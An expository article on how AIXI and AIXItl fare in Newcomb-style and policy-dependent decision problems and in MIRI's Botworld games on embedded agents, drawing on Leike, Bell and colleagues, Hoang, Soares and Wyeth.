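In a single round of Newcomb's problem, AIXI has no results of its own to learn from. In the repeated version, it plays many rounds against the same predictor. In each round, the predictor forecasts AIXI's choice, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and closes it. AIXI then chooses, collects its money and sees what the opaque box held.

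AIXI discovers what one-boxing pays only by trying it, so it may not soon learn to take one box, even though very simple learning programs can find the better of two actions.

### Two programs that experience cannot separate

Suppose AIXI takes both boxes in the first round. The predictor foresaw this, so the opaque box is empty. This result refutes every program that predicted a full box:

| Kind of program | Opaque box if AIXI takes both | Opaque box if AIXI takes one | After a first round of taking both |
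|---|---|---|---|
| Full-box | Full | Full | Refuted |
| Contrarian | Full | Empty | Refuted |
| Empty-box | Empty | Empty | Survives |
| Linked | Empty | Full | Survives |

The empty-box program, in which the box is always empty, and the linked program, in which its contents depend on AIXI's action, both predicted exactly what AIXI saw. If AIXI keeps taking both boxes, the two programs will make the same predictions in every later round, so their relative weight will never change.

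Leike proves that if the true environment is in the hypothesis class, the value that a Bayesian agent such as AIXI expects from its own policy converges to that policy's true value with probability one. The theorem doesn't cover actions the agent never takes, so Leike points out that the agent may keep following a worse policy because it underrates a better one. If AIXI always takes both boxes, it correctly expects 1,000 dollars per round.

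A predictor that makes mistakes complicates this only slightly. If a linked program's forecast is right 99 per cent of the time, its weight relative to the empty-box program falls by 1 per cent each time AIXI takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, and halves after 69 such rounds. But if the real predictor errs that often, AIXI will eventually find a full box, which refutes the empty-box program. The linked program's best remaining rival is then one that fills the box in a random 1 per cent of rounds, whatever AIXI does. The two programs make the same predictions as long as AIXI takes both boxes.

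### A gap of ten bits

This worked example, which is not a published result, calculates how much longer the linked program can be before AIXI refuses to try one box. It assumes that AIXI has already taken both boxes once, so only empty-box and linked programs have any weight. The linked programs together have $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the empty-box programs, which is the ratio for two single programs that differ in length by $k$ bits. The example also assumes that the predictor never errs, that the contents depend only on the choice in the same round, and that AIXI adds up its dollars over a known number of rounds.

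If AIXI ignores all later rounds, and so puts no value on what it might learn, its choice is the one already worked out for a single empty-box program and a single linked one. It still one-boxes if the linked program is less than about ten bits longer than the empty-box program. In a single game, that comparison leaves out the full-box and contrarian programs, but here one round of taking both boxes has ruled them out.

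Now let $n$ rounds remain, including the present one. AIXI can take one box as a trial. If it finds the million, it takes one box in every later round, and if it finds nothing, it goes back to taking both. The trial is worth more than taking both boxes throughout when

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,n+2^k\cdot 1{,}000\,(n-1)}{2^k+1}>1{,}000\,n,$$

which simplifies to $2^k<999\,n$. Each doubling of the number of rounds allows the linked program one more bit:

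| Rounds remaining | Largest gap, in whole bits, at which AIXI tries one box |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 29 |

In this model, a two-boxing AIXI never tries one box, however long it plays, although some people expect it to do so eventually. The weights stay the same while the number of remaining rounds falls, so a trial that isn't worth making now never will be. If AIXI instead discounts each round's reward by a constant factor $\gamma$ and plays forever, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $n$. This number is the same in every round, so AIXI makes the trial immediately or never.

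The result therefore depends on how many extra bits it takes to link the forecast to the action, which nobody knows. If it takes only a few, AIXI one-boxes almost at once, but if it takes a hundred, trying one-boxing is worthwhile only when more than $10^{27}$ rounds remain. The model also leaves out programs in which one-boxing has some lasting penalty. Leike notes that when a wrong action can cause a permanent loss, a Bayesian agent avoids actions it believes to be dangerous and may never explore enough to correct its prior.

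### What one trial teaches

If AIXI takes only one box, and the predictor has filled it because it predicted this choice, the result refutes every empty-box program. A thousand rounds of taking both boxes could not refute them.

The linked program still has rivals. One is a "switch" program, in which the box is empty up to the round of the trial and full from then on, whatever AIXI does. This program has to specify when the switch happens, which would ordinarily take about ten bits for round 1,000. The switch program makes the same predictions as the linked program as long as AIXI takes one box.

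To tell the two programs apart, AIXI would have to take both boxes again. This loses 999,000 dollars if the linked program is right, and gains 1,000 dollars in each of the $n$ remaining rounds if the switch program is right. The test is worthwhile only if the ratio of the switch program's weight to the linked program's is greater than $999/n$. With 1,000 rounds left, the switch program's weight would have to be at least almost equal to the linked program's. With a million, a ratio of about one to a thousand is enough.

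All this assumes that the predictor foresaw AIXI's trial of taking one box. If the predictor instead always predicted that AIXI would take both boxes, it would leave the opaque box empty, and AIXI would collect nothing from the trial. That result would rule out the strictly linked program, and AIXI would return to taking both boxes. A linked program that allows for 1 per cent errors would keep a hundredth of its former weight relative to the empty-box program, a loss of about 6.6 bits.

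Another objection is that the repeated game isn't really Newcomb's problem, because a choice today can influence tomorrow's forecast. Whether it can depends on the predictor. Suppose the predictor forecasts that AIXI will repeat its last choice. Taking one box then costs 1,000 dollars today and fills the opaque box tomorrow, so even a causal decision theorist would take one box in every round except the last. AIXI can learn this like any other delayed reward. It can also distinguish this predictor from the linked program, because the opaque box is empty in the round when AIXI switches to one box and full in the next.

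AIXI might also take one box for an unrelated reason. Suppose certain rounds, announced in advance, carry a 2,000-dollar fine for taking both boxes. An AIXI that expects an empty box takes one box in those rounds to avoid the fine, and finds a million dollars each time. A linked program fits these observations, but so does a program that fills the box whenever there is a fine. AIXI's choices depend on its history, so if they follow a simple pattern, a program can use that pattern instead of the choices to decide whether to fill the box.

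### When AIXI can see inside both boxes

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the box only if it predicts that AIXI would leave the 1,000 dollars behind after seeing the million. AIXI sees the contents, chooses, and then receives its reward.

When the box contents are visible, AIXI receives them in a percept before it acts. The chronological condition does not let a percept depend on a later action, so it excludes programs that link the contents to the action. In the opaque version, AIXI's class included these programs, and only their weight was uncertain.

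Whether AIXI sees a full box or an empty one, it expects 1,000 dollars more from taking both boxes, so it takes both. The predictor can work this out without estimating any weights, so it leaves the box empty and AIXI gets 1,000 dollars.

Once the agent can see inside the boxes, evidential decision theory also recommends taking both, because the agent's choice gives it no new evidence about their contents. An agent that chose its whole policy before the forecast could still get the million if that policy was to leave the 1,000 dollars behind whenever it saw the million.

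The argument assumes that AIXI is nearly certain to receive the money it sees. The chronological condition lets the payout depend on the action, so the hypothesis class includes programs in which the million vanishes if AIXI tries to take both boxes. If AIXI saw a full box and gave such programs more than 0.1 per cent of the weight, it would take only that box. A program that shows a full box and then stops if AIXI takes both would have a similar effect if the instruction to stop took no more than nine bits. A long history in which AIXI has always received what it saw should make the vanishing programs unlikely.

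The condition also applies only to contents that AIXI has already seen. If more rounds follow, a program may fill the next box based on the present choice, so AIXI may take only one box now to increase its reward in later rounds. It has no such reason to do so in the last round.

### Environments that depend on the policy

The predictor with visible boxes is an example of a policy-dependent environment, in which the probability of a percept depends on the agent's policy as well as on the history and the latest action. If $\pi$ is the policy and $h$ the history, it has the form $\mu(e\mid h,a,\pi)$ instead of the usual $\mu(e\mid h,a)$. For any one fixed policy, $\pi$ is a constant, and what remains is an ordinary environment. The difference appears only when two policies are compared:

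| Policy | First percept | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes whatever it sees | Opaque box's place holds an empty box | 1,000 |
| Takes one box if it sees the million, otherwise both | The same box holds the million | 1,000,000 |

The two agents' first percepts differ, although neither agent has acted yet. An ordinary environment must give the first percept the same probability in both rows, so no single ordinary environment fits the whole table. AIXI follows the policy in the first row, so a program in which the box is always empty fits its experience perfectly and is wrong only about what a different agent would have seen.

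With opaque boxes, the percept that reveals the forecast comes after the action. So if the agent's policy is deterministic and the predictor is always right, one linked program gives the correct percepts for every policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues similarly note that an ordinary Markov decision process can model the problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize in a way the predictor fails to foresee. In such a process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

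This equivalence does not hold for an agent that tosses a coin. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability one half, and the predictor knows the probability but not how the coin will land. If the predictor fills the box half the time, the box is full equally often after either choice. A linked program would wrongly predict a full box every time the agent took only one box.

### Why an exact simulator is outside the class

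An obvious way to predict a program is to run it. For AIXI this raises a problem of computability, which Leike analyses using a hierarchy of levels:

| Level | What a program can provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The answer, to any desired precision | AIXItl's actions |
| Lower semicomputable | A rising series of lower bounds that converges on the answer, with no way to tell how close it is | The probabilities in AIXI's environments |
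| Limit computable | Guesses that converge on the answer, with no way to tell when they are close | Policies within a chosen margin of AIXI's optimal value |
| Beyond limit computable | No such series of guesses | AIXI itself |

AIXI's hypothesis class can't include an environment with a perfect simulator of AIXI, which shows "full" if AIXI would take one box and "empty" if it would take both, whatever AIXI's history. Environments in the class are lower semicomputable, so a program could keep raising its lower bounds on the probabilities of "full" and "empty". One of the two has probability 1, so its bound would eventually pass one half, and the other's never would. The program could therefore compute AIXI's choice from any history, but no program can compute AIXI's choices in general.

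Leike's convergence result for Bayesian agents therefore no longer applies directly, because it requires the true environment to be in the class, which Leike calls the realizable case. AIXI may still predict well, though. A more general theorem in the same work requires only that the agent's predictions merge with the truth along the histories its own policy produces. For that, the class needs a program that gives the right percepts, even if it contains nothing like the real predictor.

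Such a program often exists. In a finite game, it can store the list of forecasts. With opaque boxes, a linked program receives AIXI's choice as input, so it doesn't have to compute it. With visible boxes, AIXI always takes both, so a program that always shows an empty box is enough. The guarantee is in doubt only if the game never ends, the percepts reveal AIXI's later choices, and no program can compute those choices.

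*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls the same requirement the "grain of truth" and notes that a hypothesis class containing the true world is hard to construct when that world includes other agents that also make predictions.

In an example from Leike, two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent considers a list of policies that cooperate until some fixed time, or until the other defects, and then defect forever. The list also includes a policy that never defects first. The best response to any set of beliefs about these policies is also on the list, so each agent's list contains the other agent's policy. But if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be on it. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments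 it considers, so two such agents can't easily include each other among those environments. Leike's solution uses reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that use the same oracle.

AIXItl has the same problem with time instead of computability. It takes far more than $t$ steps to choose an action, but each policy it compares gets only $t$ steps, so none of those policies can fully simulate AIXItl.

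### Predicting without simulating

A predictor doesn't need to run AIXI to forecast its choice. For example, a predictor with limited computing time that knows AIXI's definition could try to simulate an approximation of AIXI, and fill the opaque box only if it establishes in time that AIXI will take one box. Suppose AIXI has learned exactly how this predictor works and gives almost no weight to linked programs.

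The predictor's simulation of AIXI would have to include AIXI's simulation of the predictor, which would include another simulation of AIXI, and so on. The predictor runs out of time and leaves the box empty by default. AIXI has no time limit, so it can work out that this will happen, and it takes both boxes. The predictor's forecast is therefore correct only because of its default.

The predictor would fail if it instead filled the box by default and left it empty only when it could show that AIXI would take both boxes. It would run out of time before showing this and fill the box. AIXI would work this out, take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

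A predictor can avoid this by reasoning instead of simulating. Since AIXI gives almost no weight to linked programs, it will prefer both boxes whether it thinks the opaque one is full or empty. The predictor can therefore predict that AIXI will take both boxes and leave the opaque one empty, whatever its default.

### Hoang's impossibility theorem

A predictor can also exploit an agent's beliefs about its own decisions. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides an agent into Emma, an epistemic system that forms beliefs, and Dan, a decision system that acts. Hoang assumes that Emma gives every decision Dan could make a positive probability, since otherwise she couldn't condition on it. Emma calls a decision counterfactually bad if she would expect a higher reward on learning that Dan had made a different one.

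The theorem states that there is a problem with $n$ options in which any such agent gives a probability of at least $1-1/n$ to making a counterfactually bad decision. In the proof, Dan must choose one of $n$ closed boxes. Emma is certain that a predictor knows her data and her prior, and can therefore calculate the probability she gives to each of Dan's choices. The predictor puts a reward of 1 in the lowest-numbered box whose probability is at most $1/n$, and nothing in the others. Such a box exists because the probabilities add up to one.

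Emma can do the same calculation, so she knows where the reward is. She also gives Dan at most a $1/n$ chance of picking that box. With two boxes, if she is 70 per cent sure that Dan will pick the first, the reward is in the second, so she is 70 per cent sure that he will miss it. With a hundred boxes, she is at least 99 per cent sure. She can't expect Dan to pick the box with the reward, because the probability of that choice would then be above $1/n$ and the reward would be in a different box.

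Hoang explains that AIXI escapes the theorem because its environments can't respond to its uncertainty about its own choice. In the AIXI framework, the expected reward after an action $X$ is the same whatever probability the agent gave to $X$ beforehand:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid X,\;\mathbb{P}(X)=p]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid X,\;\mathbb{P}(X)=q]$$

Hoang doesn't count this in AIXI's favour, because a real agent is part of a world in which others can analyse it. AIXI avoids the problem only because its definition excludes it. If a predictor worked out AIXI's choice among the $n$ boxes and always put the reward in a different one, AIXI would never collect anything. It could learn that whichever box it picks is empty, since a program that reads its action can produce that result. But it couldn't represent that an agent choosing at random would sometimes win. AIXI calculates the expected reward from randomizing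 as an average of the expected rewards from the separate actions, so it never expects randomizing to do better than the best single action.

Hoang also analyses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor estimates the probability that the player will take only one box, and fills that box with the same probability. If the player believes that the predictor knows no more than she does about her choice, she should prefer both boxes, because her choice then does not affect the chance that the box is full. If she believes that the predictor has enough extra data to be almost omniscient, she should prefer one box.

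### What value-based learners converge to

Bell and colleagues study how standard value-based, model-free learning agents behave when the environment depends on their policy. Such an agent estimates the value of each action in each state, updates these estimates from the rewards it receives, and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. Unlike AIXI, it has no model of how the rewards come about.

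Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the other box holds 5. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability $p$ that the agent's policy assigns to taking only the opaque box. The action sampled from the policy does not affect the contents.

| Probability $p$ of taking one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Average reward of the policy |
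|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking one. But the policy's average reward is $5+5p$, so the best policy is always to take one box.

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. In this problem, only always taking both boxes is strongly ratifiable. They prove that if a learner's policy converges, the limiting policy must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem requires that the learner become greedy in the limit, meaning that it almost always picks an action with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. They show that the common update rules Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the accuracy condition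 if the learner keeps a table of estimates, tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. The environment must also be continuous, so that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in rewards and transitions.

A learner that settled on taking one box would therefore not keep doing so. It would occasionally take both boxes as an experiment. The predictor knows only the probabilities, so it would have filled the box anyway, and the learner would receive 15 instead of 10. Its estimate of the payoff from taking both would rise until it changed its policy, and the predictor would then start leaving the box empty.

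If the learner doesn't explore forever, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it takes infinitely often. In that case, Bell and colleagues prove the weaker result that all the actions the limiting policy takes must have equal value. Any policy without randomness meets this condition, including one that always takes one box.

Every continuous problem of this kind has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, Death forecasts which of two cities the agent will go to and waits there. The agent receives 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to pick each city with probability one half. An epsilon-greedy learner picks the action it rates highest except for a small and shrinking share of random choices, so it never picks the two cities with equal probability and can't converge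 to that policy.

A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimated value, and becomes greedier as a "temperature" setting falls. It can mix actions evenly, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem where it almost surely fails to converge. The problem's only ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions with equal probability, and a learner near that policy tends to move away from it. Their theorem assumes endless exploration, the same learning rate for every action, and choice probabilities that become ever more sensitive to small differences in the estimates.

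For single-state problems, Bell and colleagues also examine how often a learner takes each action when its policy never settles. They assume that the probability of taking an action with the highest current estimate approaches one. If the frequencies converge, every action whose frequency stays above zero must give the same reward when the agent always takes it. In their Newcomb problem, always taking one box gives 10 and always taking both gives 5, so the frequencies can't converge to a mixture of the two. If several actions keep a frequency above zero, then whenever the agent mostly takes one of them, some other action must give at least as much reward. A further condition applies to actions whose frequency falls to zero. Together, the conditions don't rule out a learner that takes one box in almost every round while its policy keeps changing, but they don't show that one exists.

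In experiments, softmax learners often converged. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They did at least 20,000 runs for each cooling schedule, and the learners reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

The results were worse in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. Neither softmax nor epsilon-greedy learners settled down in the five runs plotted for each. The epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between moves, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that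 slow-cooling softmax learners never converge in this game.

### Which results apply to AIXI

The theorem that rules out convergence to one-boxing doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI plans with a mixture of programs instead of a table of estimates and doesn't have to try every action infinitely often. Bell and colleagues leave model-based learners to future work. Their weaker result is closer to AIXI's case, since it shows that a learner that doesn't explore forever can settle on either choice. For AIXI, the difference in program length determines which choice it settles on.

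AIXI and an epsilon-greedy learner also explore differently. An epsilon-greedy learner that normally takes both boxes will at random times take only the opaque box, and the predictor can't foresee when. The box is almost always empty, so the learner concludes that one-boxing pays nothing. AIXI tries one-boxing because its formula selects that action. A predictor that can work out what the formula selects will have filled the box, so AIXI finds the million.

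This matters for proposals to make AIXI explore more. In Thompson sampling, an agent repeatedly draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the true one. Leike shows that such an agent explores enough to become optimal in the long run in environments where AIXI may not, but this guarantee is for ordinary environments. In repeated Newcomb, a Thompson sampler would take only the opaque box whenever it drew a linked program. If the predictor knew the sampler's code but not its random draws, and expected it to take both boxes, the opaque box would be empty on those trials.

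Death in Damascus shows a limitation that more experience can't remove. If AIXI breaks ties by a fixed rule, a predictor that can work out AIXI's choice will always send Death to the same city. AIXI can learn that Death is waiting wherever it goes, and will correctly expect a reward of 0 from either city. Choosing the city by a coin toss that the predictor couldn't foresee would earn 5 on average, but AIXI's formula would still value the coin toss at 0.

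## Games in which the agent's program is itself an output

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the agent's code only to find out what the agent will choose. The opaque box therefore contains the same amount for any two programs that make the same choices, however they are written. In other games the payoff depends on the code itself, so two programs that always make the same choices can receive different payoffs.

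Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used such a game in 2014 to argue against AIXItl. AIXItl's guarantees assume that the agent affects the world only through its actions. But a program running on a machine inside the world also affects the world in other ways, for example because others can read its code. Soares concluded that the program of an AIXItl inside the world is an output that the agent can't control through its action channel, and that the agent can do badly whenever this output matters.

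### A world where programs are objects

Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein had designed MIRI's *Botworld*, a toy world for studying such cases. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to fixed rules. The cells contain robots and items, and every robot carries a register machine, a simple computer whose memory is a row of numbered registers. MIRI (2014) released the technical report that April and suggested in its announcement that dualistic models like AIXI may be a poor fit for self-modifying agents, because such agents are part of their environment.

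*Exploring Botworld* describes Botworld as a tool for reasoning about formal models of AI, not a place for programming contests. Researchers put a model in an awkward situation, such as one where another agent reads its source code, and look for the smallest example in which it fails.

Register 0 of a robot's machine holds its program, register 1 its input and register 2 its output. A program acts by writing a command such as "move right" to register 2, and changes itself by copying a new program into register 0. Both are ordinary instructions for the machine, but only what the program writes to register 2 is an action in AIXItl's sense.

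A small Botworld game shows why this matters. There are two cells. The player's robot starts in the left cell with no items, and a second robot in the right cell holds a valuable item. The game lasts three turns, and the player wants the second robot to end up in the left cell. The second robot goes there only if the player's robot has stood beside it for two turns and is running exactly the smallest program that never acts. The player's robot can meet this condition by moving right and then overwriting its own program. If it runs AIXItl instead, it can still move right and then do nothing, but the second robot stays where it is because it finds AIXItl in the other robot's registers.

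AIXItl copies the action of its highest-rated candidate program, on the assumption that copying a program's outputs works as well as being that program. Some readers correctly objected that AIXItl would soon notice that doing nothing didn't bring the item, but it would learn only that the item never comes.

### The Precommitment game

Soares's main example also has two cells and two robots, and lasts five turns. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. At the end of the fifth turn, the player scores the total value of the items carried by robots in the left cell. Omega has shields, so Rob can't destroy it and take its cargo in five turns.

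Omega will trade its $100 cargo for Rob's $1 cargo, but only if it can be sure that Rob will go through with the trade. Rob's machine is large enough to run a big AIXItl, so Omega can't simulate it. Instead, Omega looks at the first eight registers of Rob's machine. The first three are the usual program, input and output registers, and the other five must contain the following:

| Register | Required contents |
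|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing |
| 4 | The command to drop the cargo |
| 5 | A wait loop that runs register 6 when it ends |
| 6 | A program that copies the command from register 4 to the output register, then runs register 7 |
| 7 | A wait loop that may run any program when it ends |

Botworld clears the output register just before it runs a robot's machine, so a program that has issued a command can pause until the next turn with a wait loop, which repeats until the register is empty. The program in the required registers therefore makes Rob wait, drop its cargo, wait again, and only then do something else.

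Omega can check this by comparing eight registers with a template. The test rejects some robots that would have dropped their cargo, which Omega accepts as the price of never trusting a robot that wouldn't. To get the $100, Rob has to do one thing on each turn:

| Turn | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to the right cell | Waits |
| 2 | Waits with its registers in the required form | Inspects Rob's registers |
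| 3 | Drops the $1 cargo | Drops the $100 cargo |
| 4 | Lifts the $100 cargo | Can lift the $1 cargo |
| 5 | Moves back to the left cell | Stays in the right cell |

A short program with these steps written into it wins the game, and *Exploring Botworld* tells readers where to find one. The program doesn't learn anything and would be useless in any other game. Soares wanted to know whether a general learning agent could discover the same solution.

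### Why more training doesn't help

AIXItl can't know the rules in advance, so a fair test has to let it practise. In Soares's version, Rob and Omega play the five-turn game repeatedly, and Rob's machine keeps its memory between games. If Rob is in the left cell at the end of a game, the reward is the value of the items there. Otherwise the reward is 0. AIXItl runs on Rob's machine, reads its percepts from the input register and writes its actions to the output register.

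Let $a$ be the five commands that Rob issues in one game, $c$ the contents of its first eight registers when Omega inspects them, and $C$ the set of contents that Omega accepts. The highest reward that Rob can get is

$$\max_a R(a,c)=\begin{cases}100 & \text{if } c\in C\\ 1 & \text{if } c\notin C\end{cases}$$

AIXItl chooses only $a$. Its own program occupies the machine, and none of its commands replaces that program with Omega's drop sequence. $c$ is therefore always outside $C$, and AIXItl's reward is never more than 1. Training can change which commands AIXItl sends, but it cannot raise this limit. Even if AIXItl acted exactly as the winning program does, by moving right, waiting, dropping its cargo, trying to lift Omega's and going home, Omega would still keep the $100.

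An engineer couldn't solve this by storing the required contents in registers 3 to 7 beforehand and running AIXItl from elsewhere in memory. Omega wants proof that the machine will run the drop sequence next, and register 0 would still contain AIXItl.

Rob is allowed to inspect Omega's code, so AIXItl might work out exactly what Omega is looking for, but knowing this wouldn't let it make the trade. It could correctly predict that Omega would trade with a robot whose registers had the right contents. If the game let it build and program a second robot, it could send that robot to make the trade. In the game as Soares set it up, it can only conclude that the trade isn't available and take the $1.

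An environment that describes the Precommitment game has to depend on the agent's code itself, whereas the policy-dependent environments in Newcomb-style problems depend on the code only through the agent's policy. AIXItl and a program that temporarily loads Omega's sequence could issue the same commands after every history, and so have the same policy, but receive different rewards.

The game doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem about AIXItl, because the theorem concerns programs' expected reward in environments that respond only to their actions. Soares was arguing against a broader claim, that AIXItl is the best program one can run within given limits on length and time. The fixed program that wins the $100 is much shorter and faster than a large AIXItl, which gets at most $1.

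Soares thought AIXI itself would fail in the same way if someone could run it in an imaginary, uncomputable version of Botworld. One critic replied that no source code implements AIXI, so it makes little sense to fault AIXI for being unable to change its code. The argument is clearest for AIXItl, which does have code that Omega can read.

### Heat as an output

Omega's demand for particular register contents might seem too artificial to matter. Soares therefore described a second game, HeatingUp, in which nobody reads any code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. Rob's payoff comes first in each cell:

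| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob needs a long computation to work out how to exploit Omega. Computation produces heat, and Omega can measure Rob's temperature. A cautious Omega defects if and only if Rob heats up. Rob can never get the 3 against this Omega, because the computation it needs makes Omega defect. Its best option is to stay cool and cooperate, which earns 2.

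AIXItl would earn 1, because it runs all its candidate programs in every cycle and heats up, so Omega defects even if AIXItl never chooses to exploit. Its definition has no option to stop computing for the length of the game. Soares concluded that an agent's implementation can affect its rewards through any side effect that others can detect.

One commenter suggested that Rob could instead run hot all the time, so that Omega could learn nothing from its temperature. Suppose Omega cares only about its own payoff and knows that Rob exploits with probability $x$. Cooperating is then worth $2(1-x)$ to Omega and defecting 1, so Omega cooperates if $x$ is below one half. Rob would then average $2+x$, more than it gets by staying cool. AIXItl already runs hot all the time, so it could benefit from an Omega like this. But Soares's Omega follows a fixed rule that both players can see, and a constantly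 hot Rob gets 1 from it in every round.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), Cole Wyeth disputes the conclusion using another version of the game, which he also attributes to Soares. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can try to crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a lot of computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys its contents if the agent gets too hot. Wyeth argues that an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware will learn how those computations affect the world. If it doesn't control them, he considers the test somewhat unfair, though he thinks the agent could still learn from similar situations to predict that it will heat up.

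Suppose one of the agent's actions sets how many candidate programs it runs in the next cycle. The agent could try a low setting, see that the box survives, and learn to use that setting near boxes with thermometers. The link between the setting and the box's survival is an ordinary connection between an action and a later percept. The setting would have to apply to the next cycle because the agent finishes the current cycle's computing before it decides to compute less.

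AIXItl as Hutter defined it has no such action, so Soares's claim about it still holds. Wyeth's reply shows that some agents that approximate AIXI avoid the failure. He points out that the answer depends on what one counts as part of the approximation, since a component that sets the computing budget can belong either to the agent or to the machine that runs it.

AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best action in every later cycle. If an agent that planned this way could set its own computation budget, it could learn that a low setting keeps the box intact, but its plans still wouldn't allow for the worse choices it might make with less computation.

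Wyeth proposes a stronger version of the game that uses this weakness. Too much heat makes the hardware fail, so the machine performs actions the program didn't choose. He argues that AIXI would not learn to expect this, because it plans its own actions instead of predicting them. In a simpler example that he credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory. After misbehaving in one of these rooms, the robot would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly.

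### An AIXItl whose actions are programs

AIXItl could win the Precommitment game if it ran on a computer outside Botworld and each of its actions were a complete program for Rob. Botworld would then be an ordinary environment that received a program and returned a reward, and AIXItl could learn which programs earned $100. Soares agreed, but his point was that AIXItl fails when Rob's own machine has to run it.

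One commenter argued that AIXItl can write programs for Rob even when it runs on Rob's machine. The commenter's design treats AIXItl as a "virtual" agent inside a larger program, which repeats four steps:

1. It gives AIXItl the current state of Rob's machine as a percept.
2. It reads AIXItl's action, which is a new program.
3. It saves a backup of the machine's current state.
4. It replaces the machine's state with the new program, but leaves the backup alone.

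The machine would probably ruin itself on an early attempt, so the commenter added three precautions. AIXItl must write its programs in a language in which every program eventually stops, the programs cannot directly access the backup, and each ends with an instruction to reload it. AIXItl receives a machine state, sends a program that runs to completion, and receives the next machine state. Many turns of Botworld may pass between two percepts, but AIXItl counts them as a single cycle.

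This design could win the $100. Omega checks only the first eight registers, so a later one can hold the backup. Before the first turn, AIXItl would write a program that moves Rob to the right cell, fills the registers as Omega requires and drops the cargo. After the second wait loop, Omega lets Rob run any program, so Rob could lift the $100, go home and reload AIXItl. The programming language would need an exception for Omega's wait loops, which end only because Botworld clears the output register.

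The same trick helps in HeatingUp. Suppose AIXItl writes a program that needs little computation, cooperates for $k$ rounds and then reloads the backup. The machine runs hot while AIXItl writes the program, so Omega defects in the first round. If Rob cools down straight afterwards, it earns 2 in each of the other rounds, for an average reward of $2-1/k$, or 1.99 over 100 rounds. AIXItl could learn, without understanding why, that programs lasting more rounds earn a higher average reward.

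The commenter admitted that the design leaves some problems unsolved. AIXItl's model still doesn't include the possibility that it will die, or the fact that it runs on the robot it is programming. AIXItl also has no control over its backup, and another robot might destroy the backup or refuse to trade with a machine that has anything in the backup's register. The commenter suggested letting AIXItl's programs include their own procedures for saving and restoring it, with automatic checks that the procedures will work. AIXItl could then store its backup elsewhere if Omega wanted a certain register empty.

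Reloading from a backup wouldn't work in the game where the second robot requires exactly the smallest program that never acts, because a machine that also holds a backup and an instruction to reload it isn't running that program. To win, AIXItl would have to erase itself permanently, and if Rob's machine kept its memory between games, Rob would never act again.

### Which guarantees survive

Soares had considered connecting AIXItl's output directly to its program registers, but argued that the result would no longer be AIXItl. Useful results about AIXItl, such as that its model of the environment improves as it receives more percepts, assume that AIXItl keeps choosing the actions. Once it overwrites itself with a different program, those results no longer apply, and the new program may not even have a model of its environment.

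The possible connections compare as follows:

| What AIXItl's output controls | Highest reward in the Precommitment game | What chooses the next action |
|---|---|---|
| The output register | $1 | AIXItl |
| The program registers | $100 | Whatever program AIXItl wrote |
| A temporary program, followed by a backup | $100 | AIXItl, if the backup survives |

AIXItl would probably not get the $100 if it were connected directly to the program registers. It begins without knowing how Botworld works or what its programs do, so its first attempt at writing to the registers would most likely replace its own program with something useless. One commenter pointed out that any agent without detailed knowledge of its world would have this problem, and that the winning program succeeds because its author knew the rules. An agent without that knowledge could do well only if its program were hard enough to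 change that it didn't do so by accident while still learning. Another commenter suggested giving the agent a guardian that stops it from harming itself until it has learned enough.

Soares's reply is less convincing against the version with a backup. As long as the backup always returns intact, the same AIXItl makes every choice, and what it sees next depends on the programs it has sent. The results about ordinary environments can then apply, if each program counts as an action and each completed run as a cycle. They stop applying if something damages or deletes the backup, which is the kind of event AIXItl's definition doesn't cover.

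Soares allowed that someone might be able to train a variant of AIXItl to win the Precommitment game, but he didn't know how or whether it was possible. He also thought this approach was an odd way to study self-modification, when researchers could start from models in which an agent chooses its next program by definition.

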